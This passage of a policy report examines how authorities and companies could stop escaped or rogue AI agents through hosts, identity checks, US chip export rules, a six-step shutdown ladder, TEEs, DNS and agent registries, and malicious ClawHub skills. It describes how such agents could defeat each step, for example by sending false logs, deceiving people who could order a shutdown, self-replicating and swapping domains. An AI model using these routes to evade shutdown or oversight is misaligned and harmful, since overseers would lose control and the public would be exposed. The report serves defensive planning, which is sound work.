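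The address also leads only to the ordinary server that sends the agent's messages. To find the GPUs, investigators need the server host's records of where the program sent its requests, and they may then have to approach a second company in another country.

A host's terms of service normally give it legal grounds to switch off a machine running an attacking agent, since they commonly prohibit attacks on other people's systems. Outsiders need a court order only if the host refuses. Even a willing host has reason to hesitate, because switching off the wrong machine could shut down an innocent customer's business.

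### Identity checks on customers

Suspending an account achieves little if the same person can open another one that afternoon. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice from banking, can delay the new account and give investigators a name, but they don't stop an agent that is already running. Lenient hosts ask only for an email address and a payment card, while strict ones ask for a passport and a live photograph, or a company's registration documents, and compare each applicant with the people they have already banned.

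In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The department's 2026 rules on remote access to chips are narrower and apply only to particular chips and countries.

The first, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, sets conditions for licenses to export certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient screens its customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

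The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and concerns customers who rent chips instead of buying them. The department had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could lawfully rent one in a third country. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent this.

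According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such companies with that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a license.

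"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. An agent on an eight-GPU machine uses about 1% of that. The rule gives data centers a reason to find out where their large customers are based, but it doesn't cover customers from most countries. Where it does apply, a rental of eight GPUs can reach the threshold only in combination with many others.

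Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide network access or register domain names to obtain their users' real identities.

#### Do identity checks stop agents?

The best-known evidence comes from *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the copy on new machines and keeping it running there. The five leading models tested could start servers at cloud companies and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks.

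The strongest of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a forged document or a synthetic face.

An agent can get around an identity check by having a human accomplice pass it, or by taking over an account whose owner has already passed it, as the July agents did at Modal. Identity checks are therefore most useful against an agent that has money but no human helper and no stolen account.

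### The Brown University escalation ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operator's control and no company stopped it. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the white paper on October 28. It arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

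| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
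| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Officials must reach many companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

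Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a proprietary model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center, which houses many companies' computers. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to shut the agent down, so step 3 fails.

Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody has a complete list of these credentials, so step 2 fails. The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent sends it false logs. KYC checks would not have helped, since the firm is a genuine customer whose identity the data center already knows.

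Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to make these steps fail together, by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. Human error can have the same effect, as when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June.

For an agent on rented machines, step 4 matters most, because the data center can act within minutes and without disrupting its other customers. If the data center refuses, Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic option. A court may take days, far longer than the ShinyHunters affiliates took to gain control of a company's cloud systems.

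Step 5 is harder to complete because a data center typically has connections to several carriers. If officials persuade four out of five to cut theirs, the agent can keep working through the fifth.

Officials must also know which building to act on. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites where an escaped system could run are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. A powerful system may also be spread across many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies responding with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and shut down the resources they depend on.

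In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready the technology for finding and controlling AI chips was. They saw no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers or imposing restrictions at the data center itself. They gave chips that can verify their own location the lowest grade, which meant the technology had no working prototype. These grades suggest that in 2025 a government mostly needed laws and agreements to control known data centers, but that finding an unregistered machine was still partly a technical problem.

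### Why a power cut would probably come too late

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut power to an escaped system quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) attributes this to grid rules that don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly. The rules also don't cover the possibility that a program in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

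The Department of Energy could try to use Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to disconnect a data center, but the data center or its utility could challenge the order in court. The section lets the department order almost any temporary change to the operation of the electricity system in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. However, its wording covers temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, and doesn't mention disconnecting a customer.

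The department has recently used this section to get data centers' own generators running. During a spell of severe cold, it issued orders to the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy (E&E News, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). On May 18, 2026, a further order allowed PJM to call on backup generators at data centers and other large customers as a last resort when rolling blackouts threaten (Gibson Dunn, *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*, 2026).

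Backup generators are the main technical weakness of step 6. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Diesel generators commonly have enough fuel for a day or two, and can run longer if trucks can deliver more. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the capacity of idle backup generators at 35 gigawatts, about the output of 35 large nuclear reactors.

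Officials would therefore have to make the data center's operator turn off the generators as well. But an operator who would obey that order would presumably also obey an order to switch off the agent's machines (step 4), without cutting power to everyone else in the building. A power cut is mainly useful when the operator is absent or has lost control of its own systems, but in those cases the generators may start automatically.

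Colgan and colleagues limit their finding to US authority over data centers that run American companies' most advanced models. They exclude civilizational emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They focus on a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They consider a power cut unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

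*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No shutdown order can help in the impossible cases, so the paper recommends investing early in resilience, to leave the AI with fewer systems it can attack.

### Decentralized compute markets

Most steps on the ladder depend on a company that can receive and carry out an order. Some developers deliberately run agents where no such company is in charge.

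In a decentralized compute market, many separate owners rent out their machines. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, matches jobs with machines, checks that the work was done and pays the owners in the network's own currency. Examples include io.net and Render Network, which offer GPUs, and Phala Network, whose machines have sealed processors. Customers need no one's approval, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay for its own computing. It therefore avoids the identity check that models had trouble with in *RepliBench*.

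The market also has no central office that can switch off a customer's machine, but each machine has an owner. Developers who don't want to trust these owners add a second layer of protection, a trusted execution environment (TEE).

#### What a TEE does and does not prevent

A TEE is a sealed area of a processor. When the agent's program is loaded into it, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and encrypts the memory the code uses. It then uses a key built into the chip to sign a report containing the fingerprint. A separate key service checks the report and, if the fingerprint matches the approved program, sends the agent's wallet key and passwords into the sealed area.

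From then on, the machine's owner can't copy the wallet key, read the agent's plans or secretly change its instructions. For the same reason, an investigator with a warrant can't get evidence that an ordinary host could copy from memory.

The owner of a machine can still halt an agent sealed in a trusted execution environment (TEE) by ending the process, disconnecting the network cable or turning off the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) credits TEEs with confidentiality (nobody can read the data) and integrity (nobody can tamper with it), but describes availability (the system stays up) as a feature of blockchains.

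A blockchain keeps running when any one of its computers fails because many others repeat the same work. A large language model needs far too much computation to run that way. An agent can keep its money on a blockchain, which no single owner can stop, but its model has to run on particular machines that their owners can turn off.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder to stop one agent without harming others. If an owner hosts ten sealed jobs and receives a complaint about one, the owner can't look inside them to find out which it is. Unless the market's records identify the job, the owner must stop all ten or none.

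### What the builders of these agents report

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who work with decentralized AI agents why they build them and what happens when something goes wrong. They conducted 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with developers, founders and researchers, whom they found through emails and referrals. They also analyzed ten recorded public talks, eight of them from a 2025 conference on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain. One researcher coded the transcripts by theme, and colleagues reviewed the work.

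The interviewees' main motive was distrust of people. Investors worry that whoever holds an agent's keys will suddenly sell its assets, and they feel safer if only the agent has the keys. One developer had put an agent entirely inside a TEE and could not access its email or Twitter account.

Others thought the word "decentralized" was an overstatement. A manager at a decentralized finance company pointed out that the models don't run on a blockchain and that the agents interact with people on centralized platforms.

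Interviewees similarly disagreed about shutdown. A developer at a decentralized cloud company thought a kill switch inside a TEE would be very difficult unless it was built in from the start, and doubted that anyone could prove an agent would never start up again. A developer at a gaming studio thought an agent written wholly as smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the entire blockchain, but added that "most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access." Two other interviewees also mentioned withdrawing such services as a way to deactivate an agent.

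These are the opinions of a small group, most of whom have a professional interest in the technology. Hu and colleagues did not cut off any agents to see what would happen. The remark about data feeds is still worth taking seriously because it contradicts the selling point of the speaker's own field.

#### Degrees of hardness

A later paper, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), proposes comparing decentralized AI agents by their infrastructural hardness, the degree to which the technical systems under an agent resist collapse or intervention by any single party. It distinguishes six layers: physical networks, internet protocols, the blockchain, the compute market, the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the agent itself. Hardness increases when more independent machines do the work, when only the agent holds its keys, when changes need broad agreement and when losing any one provider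 would not exhaust the agent's resources. An agent running on an ordinary cloud has low hardness, however sophisticated its model.

Truth Terminal scores fairly low, because Twitter could have suspended the account it used to reach the public. Spore.fun scores near the top. Its agents keep their keys in TEEs on Phala's network and issue their own tokens. Hu and Rong write that even the original developers can't terminate the agents.

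In the earlier interviews, however, a developer who had worked on Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch. The TEE server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.

The two accounts may be compatible if Hu and Rong mean that developers can't stop an agent at will, since the kill switch follows a rule fixed in advance. Either way, the kill switch shows that a server can stop an agent inside a TEE. But it does little to protect the public because it responds to the token's price, so a harmful agent whose token is rising would keep running.

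### Who owns the machines, and how many would do

Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" to mean that, in practice, no single party can end a system's existence. This is weaker than claiming that nobody can shut the agent down, because the agent always runs on particular machines, and their owners can stop it there. It then survives only if another suitable machine is available and the agent, or the market, can move the job in time. If there are several copies, survival depends on whether new ones start faster than existing ones are taken down.

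The number of suitable machines depends on the model. Many computers can run the agent's own program in a TEE. Running the model in a TEE too requires GPUs that support sealing, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a trillion-parameter model needs several of them in one machine. Such machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so their owners are more likely to be companies than hobbyists.

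Suppose a market lists 5,000 machines, but only 40 can hold the agent's large model, and six companies own them all. To halt the agent, officials need to persuade only those six companies to stop hosting it, and each has an address and a bank account. If the agent can manage with a small model that fits on one GPU, perhaps 2,000 machines with 800 owners could run it, and officials could not realistically persuade every owner. A self-sovereign agent may therefore have to choose between being more capable and being harder to stop.

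The demand that would attract more machines is not assured either. Allen and colleagues find that the mainstream AI community has not yet really adopted decentralized infrastructure, and that its supporters still need rigorous cost comparisons with centralized services. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but consider which of these dangers are realistic an open research question.

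Officials may also find someone with influence over many machines at once, such as whoever controls the key service, which must release the agent's secrets each time a copy starts on a new machine. According to the Spore.fun developer, control over an agent's updates and execution can rest with one key holder, with several who must agree, or with a vote of an online organization's members. If they refuse to release the secrets, the old copy keeps running, but a new one starts without its wallet or passwords.

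Many agents in TEEs can also be stopped without involving the machine's owner. The TEE may contain only the agent's program, which sends each request to a model hosted by an ordinary provider. That provider can stop the agent by closing the account, however well the TEE protects the agent's keys.

An agent that keeps its model and finds a new host still has to tell its partners where it has moved. Unless it has a name that stays the same when its address changes, its partners will keep sending messages to its old machine.

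## Domain names, certificates and agent directories

When an agent moves to a new machine, its operator edits one record for its domain name, and partners who look up the name reach the new machine. But several companies handle each lookup, and any of them can refuse.

### How one agent finds another

Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent wants to buy from a seller it has never dealt with. It goes through four steps:

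1. It learns the seller's domain, such as pumps.example, from a directory of agents, a search engine or an old invoice.
2. It asks a resolver, a lookup server that an internet provider or public service runs, for the domain's numeric address. The resolver asks the registry, the organization that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. The registry points it to the seller's name servers, which supply the address.
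3. It connects to that address and receives a TLS certificate, a signed file that links the domain to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) issued it after checking that the seller controlled the domain. The agent checks the signature, the name and the expiry date.
4. It fetches the seller's Agent Card and sends its first message to the address on the card.

The seller rents its domain from a registrar, a retailer that enters names in the registry's list.

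| Who can refuse | What they can do | Usual grounds | How quickly | How the seller or buyer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory operator | Remove the listing | Its own terms | Minutes, once it decides | Use another directory, or give out the domain directly |
| Registrar | Suspend the domain | Abuse, broken terms, a court order | Hours to weeks | Register a new name |
| Registry | Suspend the domain, whatever the registrar wants | Abuse, a court order | Hours to weeks | Register a name under another ending |
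| Resolver operator | Refuse to look up the domain | A security blocklist, national law | Minutes | Switch to another resolver |
| Certificate authority | Revoke the certificate | A stolen key, misuse, loss of the domain | 24 hours to five days under industry rules | Get a certificate from another CA |

Suspending the domain has the widest effect, because it eventually makes the lookup fail for everyone. If a resolver refuses to look up the domain, only the people who use that resolver are affected. Removing an agent from a directory has even less effect, because there are many directories. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) counted 104,504 agents across 15 registries in March, and the largest, Fetch.ai's AgentVerse, held 34.8% of them.

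Revoking a certificate often has little effect. The certificate authority publishes the certificate's number on a list, but many programs never check the list and accept the certificate until it expires. Certificates issued since March 2026 can last up to 200 days.

### What makes a registrar act

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars for endings such as .com and .org. Since 2024, its contract has required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt DNS abuse when they have actionable evidence of it, as ICANN's *Advisory* explains. DNS abuse means phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Registrars must also review well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours, according to the DNS Research Federation, though this deadline covers only reports from police and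 similar authorities.

These categories cover only some harmful agents. They include an agent that poses as a bank to collect passwords, because that is phishing. If an agent takes orders under its own name and never ships the goods, it is committing fraud but not DNS abuse, so this clause doesn't oblige the registrar to act. The registrar can still act under its own terms of service, as Epik (2026) did in March when it suspended two domains linked to videos of animal cruelty. ICANN's contract also doesn't cover country domains such as Anguilla's .ai, which many AI companies use.

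ICANN can punish a registrar that ignores its duty, but this takes months. Trustname advertised itself as "bulletproof", a term for suppliers that resist complaints. It left domains used to impersonate banks and a government tax agency running for weeks. ICANN sent it four breach notices in 78 days and ended its accreditation on August 27, 2026. NetBeacon Institute's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) identifies this as the first termination for DNS abuse. The termination did not take the domains down, because under ICANN's procedure another registrar takes over the existing names and their owners keep them at no extra cost.

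Most domain suspensions happen without ICANN's involvement. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April it received complaints about 10,314 domains, responded in 2.0 days on average and paused 79.1% of the domains. Registrar suspensions led ICANN to close only 23 phishing cases in May (ICANN, 2026).

NiceNIC's figures cover only domains that somebody complained about. Rose and Aaron (2026) used security blocklists instead and found that registrars and registries had suspended only small percentages of the listed domains. FUNNULL, a criminal organization under American sanctions since May 2025, could still acquire new domains.

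We lack reliable figures on how quickly suspensions typically happen. Bunton (2026) presented NetBeacon's measurements in June but still listed median times as future work. Takedowns are also hard to detect automatically, because an error page may mean that the host closed the account or only that it blocks visitors from the checker's country.

Replacing a domain name can take minutes. NiceNIC's *Domain APIs for AI Agents* advertises an MCP server through which AI assistants can register domains and manage their DNS records, paid from a balance that can be funded with cryptocurrency. If a registrar takes two days to suspend each name and the agent needs ten minutes to register another, the agent is reachable nearly all the time. But the agent's customers don't know the new name, and its directory entries still point to the old one.

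Registrars could slow this down by checking a customer's other domains whenever they suspend one. ICANN is working on a policy that would require such checks. Spamhaus (2026), which tracks abusive domains, supports it but expects difficulties where a registrar sells through resellers and knows little about the final customer.

### Publishing agents in DNS

The internet's main technical standards body, the IETF, now has a working group on how agents find one another. The group's charter, in *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), commits it to considering DNS as a basis. The charter leaves out managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them, so the group's first standards are unlikely to settle who may expel an agent.

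*DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several existing proposals, DNS-AID, which was revised in May. A company using DNS-AID publishes a record for each of its agents in its own part of DNS. One lookup can return the agent's numeric address, the protocol it uses and the location of its Agent Card. A buyer who knows only the company's domain can find an index of its agents by looking up a standard label.

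In *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) at Verisign, the registry for .com, propose new types of DNS record for the same purpose. A third proposal, AID, is an individual submission to the IETF. No working group had adopted it when Agent Community announced it in *AID is now an IETF Internet-Draft*.

Under DNS-AID, a domain's owner or the company that runs its name servers can delete an agent's record. The registrar or registry can suspend the whole domain, which removes every agent under it. Neither step erases copies that others have already made. The sample records in the DNS-AID draft allow resolvers to store an answer for an hour. Mozley and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn another agent's connection details as a skill, in which case it could keep using them long after the record is gone.

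### The Agent Name Service

Proving that a company controls a domain doesn't prove which agent is running there. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, 2025) proposed a directory that would use certificates to prove both. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) revised the design in April. Its authors work at organizations including the registrar GoDaddy, the network company Cisco and the security nonprofit OWASP. The revision is a working draft that was due to lapse on October 15 unless renewed.

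To register, the pump seller sends a registration authority its domain, its agent's software version and at least one address for messages. The authority checks that the seller controls the domain and issues an identity certificate for that version, with a name such as ans://v1.0.0.pumps.example. It then records the registration in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The seller must register again if it changes the agent's software.

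The authority has two ways to act against an agent:

- Suppression adds a notice to the log, and directories that follow the log drop the agent. The authority can reverse this.
- Revocation permanently invalidates the identity certificate. The design calls for the revocation to appear in the certificate system within five minutes.

In neither case can anyone erase the original log entry. That helps investigators, who can still see which domain and version the agent used.

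The five minutes start only when the authority revokes the certificate. Monitors have up to 24 hours to notice a DNS change. Before suppressing an agent because its live records no longer match its registration, the authority needs reports from more than one monitor and must check the evidence itself.

Courtney and colleagues mostly describe grounds for removal that concern identity, such as a domain that has lapsed or changed owners, and leave judgments about behavior to separate scoring services. A seller that takes money and ships nothing could therefore keep a valid ANS identity while its score fell sharply.

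Buyers also choose how much to check. Some will check only the ordinary TLS certificate, which comes from a different CA with its own revocation process. They could connect to an agent without noticing that the authority had revoked its identity.

ANS is already in commercial use. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a live registry based on it, and MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* shows business customers how to register agents from MuleSoft's management software. If an agent's domain also comes from GoDaddy, GoDaddy can both suspend the domain and revoke the agent's identity.

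### Decentralized identifiers

ANP has no registration authority, but the decentralized identifier (DID) it recommends still depends on a web domain. The web host can delete the DID document, and the registrar or registry can suspend the domain. The owner still has the key and can publish it on another domain, but the agent then has a new identifier. Only partners who saved the key can recognize it as the same agent.

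Other forms of DID don't depend on a domain. In the did:key form, the identifier is an encoded copy of the public key, so no company holds an entry it could remove. The owner can't revoke the identifier either, even if somebody steals the private key. The identifier contains no network address, so the agent still has to tell others where to reach it.

### Blockchain registries

ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. A smart contract gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, that file can include an A2A Agent Card, an MCP address or a DID. The token's owner can change the pointer or transfer the token, but the standard provides no way for anyone else to delete the entry.

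That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because some versions of the registries have code that can be changed after launch. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* describes these versions. *erc8004 0.4.0*, a developer kit, connects to an upgradeable registry while advertising its identifiers as "censorship-resistant". Whoever controls the upgrades could add a way to remove agents, and a court could order them to do so if they are an identifiable person or company.

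Where the description file is stored also matters. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration on three blockchains up to May 13. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% of agents had the file embedded in the pointer, where no web host can delete it. On Base, 27% kept it on an ordinary website.

Even an embedded file usually points buyers to a service hosted elsewhere. On BNB Smart Chain, nearly 70% of the services that working entries declared were websites. If a registrar suspends a website's domain, the blockchain entry remains, but its link to the site stops working.

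Few of the entries lead to a working agent in any case. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations:

| Blockchain | Registrations | Share with a valid file and at least one declared service |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% |

That leaves about 12,000 potentially usable agents, though other counts differ widely. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) reports 1,172,447 registered services. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined 34,019 agents and classed about 95% as inactive, so registrations are a poor guide to how many agents are in use.

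If nobody can delete a dishonest agent, buyers could still use reviews to avoid it. ERC-8004 has a reputation registry for this, but reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at under six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. They calculated that a single extreme score could lower the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. A dishonest seller can use extra wallets to inflate its own rating just as cheaply.

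### One suspension, two agents

Suppose a dishonest pump dealer runs two agents on one rented server. The sales agent waits for buyers at the dealer's .com domain. The purchasing agent contacts manufacturers and orders stock on credit that the dealer never intends to repay. After complaints about the sales agent, the registrar suspends the domain.

New buyers soon start having trouble finding the sales agent, though some DNS resolvers have stored earlier answers and may keep returning its address for up to two days. By Wednesday afternoon the lookups fail, and no new buyer can fetch the Agent Card.

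A buyer who saved the server's numeric address can still place orders. The TLS certificate remains valid, so the buyer's program can connect to the saved address and check the certificate against the old name. This works until the certificate expires. The dealer can't renew it because a CA can no longer confirm that the dealer controls the domain. Once it expires, the two sides need another way to authenticate, such as a public key that the buyer has stored and trusts directly.

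The purchasing agent keeps working because it looks up the manufacturers' domains, not the dealer's, and the manufacturers reply over connections it opened. The sales agent is also still running after the suspension, but it gets no new customers. To stop the purchasing agent, the manufacturers have to ask the server's host or the model provider to stop it, or refuse its orders themselves.

Agents can coordinate on a large scale without domain names. The about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident coordinated through a shared software store, so no registrar could have separated them.

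The purchasing agent would need a name if the manufacturers required it to prove who it was. Under ANP, a manufacturer's agent fetches the caller's DID document, which it couldn't do once the dealer's domain was gone. Under ANS, the caller presents its identity certificate, which the registration authority is supposed to revoke if the domain keeps failing the authority's checks. Some websites have begun asking agents to sign their requests, which could make more client agents vulnerable to a domain suspension.

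No registrar or certificate authority is known to have acted against an AI agent as such. Some have probably cut agents off without knowing it, since a complaint about a phishing site rarely shows whether a person or a program is running it. Trustname and the other cases show what registrars can do to a domain, but not how well this works against an agent that can register a replacement domain itself.

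## Registries for tools, skills and model files

The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent can't contact a seller until somebody installs the agent's software. Much of that software comes from registries, which are public catalogues of tools, skills, code packages and model files. A registry can stop supplying a file, but it usually can't control copies that people already have.

### What agents download

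The manufacturer might use all of these:

- Tool servers, which offer the agent tools over MCP. The protocol's own project runs the MCP Registry, and a company runs a larger catalogue called Smithery. A tool server can run on its developer's computers (a remote server) or on the user's own machine (a local server).
- Skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular task. The main file, SKILL.md, is ordinary text that the agent reads and follows, and the folder may also hold scripts. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines.
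- Code packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, its equivalent for Python. Many local tool servers are packages of this kind.
- Model weights, mostly from Hugging Face.

| Download | Who can withdraw it | What happens to copies in use | Remote disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool | The server's operator (a registry can only remove the listing) | The tool stops for everyone | Yes |
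| Skill from ClawHub | ClawHub | They keep working | None documented |
| Package from npm or PyPI | The registry, or the author within limits | They keep working | None, unless the package relies on a remote service |
| Weights from Hugging Face | Hugging Face or the uploader | They keep working | None |

Removal ends new downloads from one registry. A recall would also disable existing copies, and only a remote tool reliably allows that.

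### Switching off a remote tool

In June 2025 the software company Asana found that a bug in its MCP server could show one customer's data to another. It took the server offline for nearly two weeks, and during that time no agent could use it. Asana didn't have to find the agents or ask their owners to update anything.

The MCP Registry couldn't have done this, because it stores descriptions and addresses while the servers run elsewhere. Its maintainers can mark an entry as deleted, which lets other catalogues that copy the list drop it too. An agent that has already saved the server's address can still use the server. Smithery has somewhat more power, because it can refuse users who reach a server through its login.

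Some local tools also depend on a remote service. If the manufacturer installs a payment company's official MCP server, the package runs in the office but sends each request to the payment company. If the company revokes the manufacturer's key, the package stays on the disk but no longer works. Microsoft's Playwright server, by contrast, controls a web browser on the user's machine without needing Microsoft's permission for each action.

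### A study of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the tool survey that Acharya and Gupta cite, measures which tools developers publish and which ones people install. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, searched Smithery and the code-sharing site GitHub for MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, projects with no stars from other users and entries that weren't usable servers, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

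Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to their monthly downloads from npm and PyPI. Action tools' share of these downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, so the rise came more from what people chose to install than from what was available.

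Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations, not tool calls by agents. Stein had to treat each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloads also leave out remote servers, so the rise to 65% describes software that people install on their own machines, where a registry can't switch it off.

Two other trends in the data weaken registries as control points. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code the agent writes, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. If a registry removes a tool for sending payments, an agent with a browser can try the payment company's website instead. Developers are also building tools faster with AI. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. An agent that can write its own connector in a few minutes doesn't need a replacement from a registry.

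### The malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-documented removals are from ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that in early 2026 anyone could publish a skill there with one SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Publishers did not have to prove their identity.

Attackers used this to publish hundreds of fake cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and office tools. The instructions for a typical one required the user to install a "prerequisite" first. This was a program that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) and Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, from a Chinese security company, give these dates:

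| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27 | The first malicious skill appears |
| January 31 | Bulk uploading begins, with 386 malicious skills from seven accounts |
| February 1 | Koi reports 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| February 3 | A notice on GitHub announces that the skills have been removed by hand |
| February 5 | Sixty are still available and have 14,285 downloads between them |
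| February 16 | Koi's count reaches 824 among more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages by February 5, far more than Koi had, because it searched ClawHub's history and included packages that were already gone. Twelve accounts had published all 1,184, and one of those accounts had published 677.

ClawHub removed most of the skills within about three days of the bulk upload, but by then the attackers already had the stolen passwords, and the program that took them could run without the skill. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills from the same period that posed as automatic updaters. These skills added a scheduled task to the victim's computer that kept the attackers' connection open even after the victim deleted the skill.

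ClawHub then added several defenses. Antiy CERT reports that ClawHub began hiding any skill that three users had reported, though three dishonest users could presumably hide a rival's skill this way. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every new skill and re-check active ones daily, and that ClawHub would immediately block downloads of any skill VirusTotal judged malicious. ClawHub can also ban a publisher and cancel the tokens that the publisher's programs use to log in, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

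Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May and still found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. One skill's file began with the harmful command, followed by 22 megabytes of filler that made it too large for many scanners to process. Another security company had publicly identified this skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

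### Why scanners leave so much to judgment

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. The best of the tested scanners that skill sites use missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

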